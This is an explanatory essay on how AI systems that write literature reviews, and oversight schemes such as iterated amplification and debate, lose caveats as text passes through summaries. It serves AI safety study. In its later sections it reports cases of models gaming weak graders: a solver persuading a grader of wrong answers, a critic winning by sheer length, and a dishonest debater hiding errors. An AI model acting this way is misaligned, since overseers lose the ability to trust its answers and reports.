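A literature review is harder to check than a summary of one paper, because it may draw on a hundred papers and few readers will open more than one or two. AI systems can now produce such a review from a single request, often by dividing the work among several language models, called agents, which pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source systems of this kind. A coordinating agent plans the report, other agents search the web and condense what they find, others turn the results into notes with citations, and the coordinator assembles the final text.

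A different caveat is at risk at each step.

| Step | What the system does | Caveat most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns the question into queries and collects papers | That other studies exist, especially negative ones |
| Selection | Picks the papers to use | Who disputes the claim |
| Reading | Reads the full paper, or only the abstract if the rest is behind a paywall | How certain the result is |
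| Extraction | Notes each paper's findings | Whether the paper still stands, and whether its main result was a disappointment |
| Drafting | Combines the notes | Where the papers conflict, and for whom each result holds |
| Citation checking | Compares sentences with their sources | What evidence a claim rests on |

The steps don't always come in this order. One of the three systems, MS-Agent, writes its outline before it searches, which could lead it to look mostly for papers that fit the outline.

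### Which papers get in

An AI system can only review the papers its search finds. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had a model write reviews from papers in two open databases. One review, on the ethics of AI in education, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the evaluators considered essential. The databases may not have included their work. No search would have found the antidepressant trials that companies never published.

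Models that cite from memory tend to name famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers named by ten models had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the same fields had 50 to 100.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models write replacements based on the sentences on either side. For the same kind of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers the authors had chosen. The gap was much smaller for citations that criticized a paper or contrasted it with the author's own work, and for these, two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

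The models also wrote fewer contrasting citations, which made up 10.7 to 17.2 percent of their total, compared with 19 percent of the authors'. Depending on the model, 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the authors' contrasting sentences became supporting ones, while only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of supporting sentences became contrasting. The neighboring sentences alone often don't indicate that the author was about to object. But that doesn't explain why five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the authors had, and giving GPT-5.1 web search hardly changed its tone.

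The models did avoid one human bias. Authors cited themselves or a recent coauthor 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for the models.

A model might favor famous papers for their reputation or their content. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to separate the two. Models picked the best of ten computer science papers for a question. The researchers then swapped the credentials of prominent and obscure papers, including citation counts, journals and authors' records, but left the titles and abstracts unchanged. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their pick in 22 to 27 percent of cases.

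That is weaker evidence that models favor prestige than it seems. Models can give different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the changes may be chance. When middle-ranking papers received inflated credentials instead, GPT-5.4 and Claude chose them slightly less often than chance would predict. Jinadu and colleagues also found that a model's explanation does not reliably show what influenced its choice. Across eight models, a firm instruction to ignore prestige cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6 to 7.6 percent, but the share of picks that changed fell only from 44.2 to 31.4 percent.

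In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the credentials of 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique by inventing the authors' names, shuffling the years and removing the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies then wrote short reviews, each from a random set of 30 papers, and could cite at most ten. If the models had chosen at random, the tenth of the papers cited most in these reviews would have received 15.6 percent of the citations. They received 23.3 to 30.2 percent. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it had seen each of them about 30 times.

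The models mostly favored the same papers, even across companies. They favored work on the core method and neglected applications to areas such as speech. A review could therefore miss some caveats about scope, because researchers often learn from applied papers whether a method works outside its original setting.

Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked almost random. This doesn't show that the experts chose better, and one of them did 41 of the 53 sets, so the result is weak evidence of how experts in general choose. Still, a paper that one expert overlooks may appear in another expert's review, while a second model will probably overlook the same papers as the first because the models share a preference. Even the best mixture of the 11 models kept more than half of the excess concentration.

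The choice of papers can change a review's outlook. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote two reviews on changing the world's food systems from the same pool of 280 papers. The model chose the papers for one review and the researchers chose them for the other, and the two selections overlapped by only 20 percent. The review based on the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and attentive to power, though nobody had asked for either outlook. This is a single case, and the researchers judged the results themselves, but it resembles the salt dispute, where reviewers reached opposite conclusions from different studies.

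### Reading only the abstract

Many papers are behind paywalls, so an AI system may have only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether seeing only the abstract would make a result seem more certain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B read about 14,000 full articles from eight journals. For each article, it rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

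In six journals, covering fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the model rated the claim weakest in the discussion section. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings did not clearly differ between sections. A system that skips the discussion of a healthcare paper could therefore miss some of the authors' doubt before it starts writing.

The model was given the whole article when it rated each section, so the study doesn't show what a model would write from the abstract alone. The study also used only one model and articles from one publisher, and no human readers rated the same sections. Thelwall argues that human ratings were unnecessary because the question was how a model interprets the text. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that medical researchers often acknowledge a limitation in one part of a paper and ignore it in another.

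### Retracted papers and flattering abstracts

A retraction is a caveat that a journal adds after publication, so a model can't find it in the paper's original text. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly said that 82 to 88 percent of these papers had not been retracted. They seldom made the opposite mistake, calling at most 55 of 34,070 sound papers retracted.

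Internet access helps an AI system avoid citing retracted papers only if the system checks for retractions. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited on record, for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. When asked for an overview of the topic, Microsoft Copilot included two of the 15 without a warning, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, included eight. ChatGPT 5 did best across all five tasks, which included summarizing the paper and explaining why the journal had withdrawn it, but it got all five right for only eight papers. None of the three research tools got all five right for any paper. Paid versions may do better.

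*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on this. The score is

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

A review with 40 supporting citations, one of them retracted, would score 0.975 even if the retracted paper were the only large trial in the review. The score would be more useful alongside a test of whether the conclusion still holds without that paper.

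Models can also be misled by spin, the favorable wording that some authors use for disappointing results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin, and on versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. Spin raised cancer experts' ratings of the treatments' benefit by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it raised every model's ratings by more.

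Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized spin 97 percent of the time when asked to look for it, but was still more easily swayed by it than the experts were, so failure to recognize spin doesn't fully explain the problem. Labeling the spin in the request can reduce its effect. Part of the shift may have been reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes included extra unfavorable results. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

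### Do the references exist, and do they support the claim?

Liu and colleagues had models cite papers from memory. A large database contained 39.5 to 81.9 percent of the papers the models named, compared with 86.7 percent of those the human authors had cited. Having models choose from a list largely prevents invented references. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave models a list of 30 papers, at most 1.2 percent of the references were invented.

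A real reference may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which OpenAI's Deep Research cited a page that supported the claim 78 percent of the time, and Claude with search did so 94 percent of the time. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

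Hirsch and colleagues found much lower rates in the three open systems. Of the claims that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. These rates are low partly because a claim without any citation counted as a failure. In a larger test of AI-Q, 87.6 percent of its citations held up, but only 64.5 percent of its claims had adequate support. A reader who checked a few citations would therefore find most of them sound but would miss the claims that had none.

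Agents made relatively few mistakes when they condensed one document at a time, with errors in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of the outputs checked. Combining several documents was much harder. In MS-Agent, the weakest model made almost no mistakes when it summarized single pages, while a stronger model that turned notes into chapters made mistakes in 61.6 percent of sentences. Most of those mistakes were statements that its notes did not support, and some were missing or incomplete citations.

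TrajectoryKit's coordinator often attributed precise, invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of quality, so a high overall score doesn't mean that a report's citations are sound.

Giving AI-Q's coordinator excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes seemed to help, as did telling it not to use anything without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points, with a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be quite different.

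### Lists and arguments

A review should also explain how papers fit together and why they disagree. In an evaluation published in August 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the AI reviews they studied often just described one paper after another. One passage went from a paper on scientific collaboration to one on postdoctoral training to one on a video game without connecting them. Models that could take in more text at once cited more relevant work but also repeated themselves more.

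When an AI-written review summarizes studies one by one, readers can miss caveats even if every sentence is accurate. For example, the review could describe one trial in which a drug worked and another in which it failed, but not mention that the patients in the second trial were older.

This is weak evidence about current systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote only 20 reviews, and one of two researchers scored each. All 20 scored "good" or "excellent", with no human reviews for comparison. Chaudhry works for a company that sells an AI tool for literature reviews, which might have encouraged a more favorable verdict.

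Moderators at arXiv, the site where most computer scientists post their papers, had made a similar complaint. In October 2025 they announced that the computer science section would take review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. They said that AI had made such papers quick to write, and that most of the reviews they received were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule also applies to human-written reviews, and an AI-written review can still be posted if it meets the same requirement.

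Other tests put AI much closer to experts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared summaries of the research on clinical questions without knowing who had written them. The expert-written summaries scored highest and beat those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from Claude Sonnet's. With ten raters, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The specialists could tell expert writing from AI writing only 64 percent of the time.

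AI can also analyze and criticize. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged referees' reports on papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They rated GPT-5.2's report as good as or better than the best human referee's on nearly half of the papers. The AI referees raised more important points than the human ones, but were wrong more often. Criticizing one paper differs from reconciling fifty, but both require noticing what the evidence fails to show. AI reviews are therefore probably not permanently limited to description without analysis, and newer models may already do better.

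Progress is hard to track automatically. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare anonymous AI-written reviews in their own fields. Standard AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts (a correlation of 0.47) and were worst at judging structure and suggestions for further research. A judge calibrated on the experts' choices reached 0.78, about the same as the agreement among the experts.

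### Bolder sources for the next review

AI also helps write the papers that later reviews will summarize. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed.

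Jang and colleagues think this pattern fits AI removing signs of doubt. That is plausible, since models often make sentences sound more certain when they reword them. But they didn't know which authors had used AI, and it may not be the only cause. They cite an estimate that by September 2024 AI had substantially modified about 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts. If hedging had stayed the same in the other abstracts, the modified ones would have had to lose practically every hedge to produce a fall of 22.8 percent. AI use may have been higher at these conferences or in 2025, and light editing can also remove a "may". Human habits were changing too. Thelwall's study of abstracts cites a count in which hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

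The fall in hedging also doesn't prove that the newer papers claim too much, because some of the lost hedges may have been only polite. The comparison covers one field and doesn't include reviews, but it does give a reason to worry about feedback. If AI makes abstracts bolder and AI-written reviews then rely on them, those reviews could sound too certain even if the models that wrote them repeated the abstracts' claims unchanged.

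Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a different kind of feedback, adding the papers that models had written to the pool for the next round until the 120 original papers made up only 8 percent of it. The originals still received 15.6 percent of the citations, almost twice their share of the pool, but the models still chose among them according to the same preferences. The simulation showed papers at random, whereas a search engine that ranked papers by citations could concentrate citations further.

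### Checks that people seldom make

Human reviewers rarely have time to compare every sentence with its source, and about one quotation in six in medical papers is wrong. Software can check them all. The method that Hirsch and colleagues used on a sentence works as follows:

1. A model looks for passages in the source material that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence counts as invented.
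2. The model discards passages that have no citation of their own and checks whether the rest are enough.
3. It compares the citations on those passages with the citations on the sentence, and reports any that are missing.

The method agreed with human judges on 76 percent of 50 sentences. At that rate, a review with 200 cited sentences would produce about 48 disagreements, some only over the type of mistake. The method is good enough to show an editor where to look, but not to correct a review without supervision. The human judges also disagreed with each other on some sentences, which a third judge then decided.

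The result also depends on how much of the source the software has access to. With just a title or abstract, it can't detect a restriction that appears only in the full text.

Retractions are easier to check, because public databases list them and a program can look up every reference just before publication. Neither check will find a study that the review left out. To look for such omissions, an editor could have AI draft the review several times from different selections of papers and compare the conclusions, work that would take a human team months.

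## Passing reasoning through summaries in iterated amplification and debate

AI systems that write literature reviews divide up the reading to get through it faster. Some AI safety researchers want models to divide up their reasoning so that people can supervise work they can't check as a whole.

Developers train models partly by having people demonstrate good answers or choose between a model's answers. This fails when people can't tell which answer is good, or can't spare the time to find out. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Judging a summary of a scientific field would take far longer.

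Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Iterated amplification, factored cognition and debate are proposed ways to deal with it. In each, a person judges a small piece of the work and relies on short texts that stand in for the rest. Those texts can lose caveats, just as a review article can.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a human expert, H, could train a model, X, as follows:

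1. **Split.** H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, such as which of two transit plans is better, and breaks it into subquestions about cost, usefulness and risk.
2. **Answer.** Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. **Combine.** H reads the answers and uses them to answer the original question.
4. **Distill.** The developers train X to give H's combined answer directly. This step is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the result of a longer process without running it.
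5. **Repeat.** H now has better helpers and can take on harder questions.

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X has learned, and X learns those answers too. If everything works, X ends up giving roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of H would reach.

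Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle, with a simple program in place of the human. One puzzle resembles tracking a card through repeated shuffles. To find where the card is after 32 identical shuffles, the program splits the problem into two questions, first where the card is after 16 shuffles and then where a card in that position would be after 16 more. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model given the correct answers.

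The puzzles are a poor test of whether caveats survive, because the card's position after 16 shuffles is an adequate summary in the strict sense that nobody needs anything else to work out the rest. The program could return one crude caveat, a question mark, when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive.

In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks, so the evidence about it comes mostly from experiments on its parts.

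### Factored cognition and debate

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can solve a complex problem by splitting it into pieces that make sense on their own. Someone working on a piece of a physics problem might not even know it involves physics. Iterated amplification depends on this idea because each copy of X sees only its own subquestion.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a method in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. Each model tries to win, and a human judge picks the winner by deciding which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

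Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the arguments about beaches, weather and cost. The debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, but if both players are good, their failure to find better replies is evidence about the paths they didn't take.

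Bob's reply about the passport also restored a missing caveat, that Alice's objection was true only of the ordinary service. As Alice's opponent, Bob had a reason to mention it. An author who cites a paper seldom has an opponent who gains by pointing out what the citation left out.

### The argument from science

The history of scientific summaries suggests that these schemes will have trouble with caveats. The argument runs as follows:

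1. Each step passes on a summary of its reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.
2. Summaries lose caveats more often than they restore them.
3. A later step that has only the summary can't recover what an earlier step dropped.
4. Losses therefore accumulate, and the final answer will be broader and more certain than the reasoning justifies.

Iterated amplification satisfies the first premise by design, since H sees the helpers' answers but not their work. Debate satisfies it only partly, because the debaters can bring the judge back to a detail. Most of the evidence from human authors and language models supports the second premise, but recent models add needless qualifications when asked to defend a text, so the losses need not always make claims sound more confident. The third premise is the data-processing inequality, which holds only if nobody goes back to the source.

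If a caveat survives each level with probability p, independently of the other levels, it survives n levels with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of keeping the caveat at each level | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 5 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

If each helper keeps nine caveats in ten, five levels of helpers lose 41 percent of them. If the right decision depends on three separate caveats, the chance that all three survive is about 21 percent. *MaxIM* (2026) gives a related result for models that keep updating a running summary. Under certain assumptions, the total information lost is at most the number of steps times the most that any one step can lose. Long chains can therefore be safe, but only if each step loses very little.

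More helpers can make up for careless ones. Suppose three helpers independently summarize the same material, and each keeps a caveat with probability 0.7. All three drop it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so at least one keeps it 97 percent of the time. Over five levels, the caveat survives 87 percent of the time with three such helpers at each level, compared with 17 percent with one.

This calculation makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that whoever combines the three summaries keeps a caveat that only one of them mentions. If that person or model keeps only what most of the summaries include, the caveat survives a single level only 78 percent of the time. The second is that the helpers make different mistakes. If they share a bias, so that they all keep a caveat or all drop it, it survives 70 percent of the time, the same as with one helper. Copies of one model are especially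 likely to share a bias, and even models from different companies tended to favor the same papers when they wrote literature reviews.

### Summaries of summaries of books

Wu and colleagues tested a simplified form of amplification on novels. They cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining. The people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text it was made from. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries.

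The best model's book summaries were on average much worse than those written by people who had read the books, although about 5 percent of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that built up from step to step.

A mistake in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how a lost caveat can pass through such a system. In one passage, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". Someone who judged the next summary against this one would have had no reason to object if it repeated the error.

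Other information disappears even if no helper makes a mistake. Small signs of growing resentment between two characters may each be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are a main theme of the book. Similarly, twenty small trials might each hint at a rare side effect too weakly for a summary to mention it. This sort of caveat has almost no chance of surviving the first level of summaries, and adding more helpers doesn't change that.

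Wu and colleagues also had another model answer questions about the stories. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, it scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the top and 18.5 with the final summary. This is unsurprising because the lower-level summaries were longer, but it confirms that the last step discarded material that some readers needed.

The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A model that can read an entire novel would avoid the mistake about the dance, but it would still have to divide up anything too long to read at once, such as the literature of a whole field.

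### Strangers with ten minutes each

Ought, a research organization, tested factored cognition with people. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute shifts. Each player started on a problem they had never seen, using the notes and code that earlier players had left. The players solved four of the 40 problems in 48 hours of work. One problem passed through 41 people, and a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

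Every player had the full code, so that mistake didn't come from a lost caveat. It shows that keeping the record isn't enough if nobody has time to read it. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole shift reading them. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans warn against concluding much from the low success rate. The players were inexperienced, most of them worked on only a few problems, and the experiment included no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

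Ought later switched from having people solve problems in pieces to having them judge arguments in pieces. Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The experts supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

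With 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, the best settings classified 69 percent of the claims correctly, but Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under other reasonable settings, accuracy fell as low as 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim seem likely. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were so scattered that the caveat the judges needed could not fit into the 200-character quotations the experiment allowed.

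*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which handing out subtasks helped people check facts and answer questions about a text but failed completely when they had to detect deception. The failure came from how researchers split the task. The subquestions brought out what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers could have left the supervisor without the information they wanted.

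### Counting the facts that survive a discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the survival rate in the calculation. The researchers used GPT-5 to break 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into separate facts, and to mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Several copies of a model each received some of the facts and a starting opinion, then discussed the issue for three rounds. Another model then checked which facts the copies still mentioned.

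Between a fifth and nearly three-quarters of the critical facts had disappeared by the third round, depending on the model and the topic. When all copies of Gemini 3 could read each other's statements about the moral dilemmas, they kept 93 percent of the critical facts in the first round, 91 percent of the remainder in the second and 91 percent in the third. These rates are close to the 90 percent used in the calculation. GPT-4.1 did much worse on the news stories, with rates of 66, 66 and 74 percent. Losses shrank sharply after the first round when models repeatedly paraphrased scientific findings, but they did not do so here.

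Discussion caused much of the loss. When copies of GPT-4.1 wrote three rounds of statements about the news without reading one another's, they lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 percent when they discussed it. The facts that survived were also more general than those that disappeared, just as scientific claims become more general on their way into textbooks.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. A participant may stop repeating a fact because everyone has already heard it, and the fact remains in the transcript. Wan and colleagues also report that the groups reached the wrong verdict in 19.2 percent of a set of easier moral cases, but the researchers had selected cases that a single model got right. Almost any other procedure would look worse than that model on cases chosen that way.

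Mixing models seemed to help a little. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7 percent for a group of three GPT models. But Gemini and Qwen also kept many more facts than GPT-4.1 when each discussed only with copies of itself. The average across the three single-model groups was between 53 and 56 percent, so mixing the models added only about four to seven points, much less than the calculation with three independent helpers would predict.

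### Does an opponent help the judge?

The debate experiments measure judges' accuracy, not whether caveats survive, but a judge who learns of a missing caveat should be right more often. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not improve.

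AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining AI judges helped significantly, however many there were. In panels of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. This reversed in panels of different models. The same-model result looks like the problem of shared bias, with the added difficulty that the one helper who kept the caveat may be talked out of it.

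Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge mostly summarized the critic's objection as one more opinion. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

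A debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to say where, just as a standard test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing what divides it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this by splitting a problem into many parts when neither side can tell which one is wrong. It proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be right, which doesn't require locating the mistake.

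### Reopening the record

The comparison with science fails in an important way, because information omitted from a scientific summary may be gone, like the doses in Porter and Jick's letter, while a computer can save every question and answer in a reasoning tree. Someone who doubts the result can read any part of the tree or put a new question to the same helper. The copies also have no careers to protect and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, are trained only to solve the problem they receive.

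The third premise of the argument no longer holds when readers can return to the source. In Wu and colleagues' system, a reader who wondered about the marriage proposal could have traced it from the book summary to the original passage in a few steps. In a debate, the critic could point the judge to the faulty summary at each level, so the judge would end up reading 600 tokens instead of a novel. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a general version of this for idealized debates. The number of places a judge has to check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks.

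A saved tree helps only if someone uses it. Suppose again that each level drops a caveat 10 percent of the time, but a check catches half of those omissions. The caveat then survives each level 95 percent of the time and all five levels 77 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent without the check. Asking the same helper to summarize again may produce the same omission. A specific question, such as "Which patients was this about?", is more likely to recover the caveat, but someone has to think to ask it.

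Distillation removes much of this advantage. The distilled model answers directly, without subquestions, so there is no tree to inspect. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model may learn to solve the task in a completely different way. They consider this a strength, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. But if someone asks the distilled model why it left out a caveat, its explanation may be unrelated to the reasoning that H and the helpers used.

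The omission can also spread. In the next round, the distilled model becomes the helper, and H builds new answers on the model's. A caveat missing from the training answers will be missing from every later answer that depends on them. Fleck saw a similar cycle in the training of scientists.

Debate has the same weakness. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the model can answer without a debate, so a user would see no objections unless the developers chose to run one.

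Developers could limit the damage by saving the trees produced during training and by occasionally working through a full tree to check whether the distilled model's answer still matches. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme of this kind, in which a human, with the model's help, inspects the model whenever it changes. Developers could also train the model to include caveats and sources in its answers. Wu and colleagues did not attempt distillation, so their results don't show how well caveats would survive it.

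### Keeping the caveats

The simplest protection is to attach the evidence to each answer. Wan and colleagues suggested but did not test a shared ledger of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats. An entry for Porter and Jick's finding might read "Addiction was rare; hospital patients with no history of addiction; doses not given", with a link to the letter. A helper that used the finding would have to keep each restriction or record why it dropped it. A program could check that every dropped restriction had a recorded reason, but not whether the reason was good.

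People and models that judge the combined answer also need access to the material it is based on. Wu and colleagues thought that letting their labelers consult the original text might have limited the buildup of errors, but the models of the time could not read enough text at once, and consulting it would have made the labelers' work harder.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the loss between two communicating models into what the sender leaves out, what the receiver fails to take in, and what the receiver takes in but doesn't act on. A ledger prevents only the first of these losses. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found, on artificial tasks, that models could struggle to use even a complete message, and that a compact message could work as well as letting the receiver ask questions. A list of every caveat could therefore fail for the same reason as the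 relay players' ten pages of notes.

Summaries also need to include disagreement. If three helpers split two to one, reporting the count and the dissenter's reason takes one more sentence than reporting only the majority's answer, and it also reveals a discursive dilemma. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) found the effect described in its title. Its participants gave both a private answer and a public one, so the two could differ.

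But preserving disagreement doesn't necessarily preserve evidence. When Wan and colleagues told models to be stubborn, the models kept their different opinions but lost about as many facts as they did without the instruction. A dissenting helper should therefore have to name the fact behind its dissent. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can show why the question can't be answered. Without that condition, a model could win by calling every question uncertain.

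A developer could also reward a critic for finding caveats that a summary dropped. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show both the promise and the risk of training a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems that a weaker model graded. Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the grader of wrong answers. Training the same model to criticize solutions as well largely prevented this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training with the correct answers.

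In early trials, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, which swayed the grader. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this sometimes leaves too little room for a nuanced argument. A critic rewarded for every caveat would have a similar incentive to invent them, which could fill the summary with unsupported qualifications.

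The reward could discourage this by requiring the critic to quote the source and say which decision the caveat would change. It could also penalize false alarms. If the critic gains one point for a caveat the judge confirms and loses three for one the judge rejects, it should object only when it is more than 75 percent sure. The judge would have to open the source to confirm the caveat, since the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments helped only judges who checked their claims.

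Such a critic would look for caveats that matter to the question at hand. It may leave out a caveat that a later question depends on, so developers should keep the tree even after a distilled model has replaced it.
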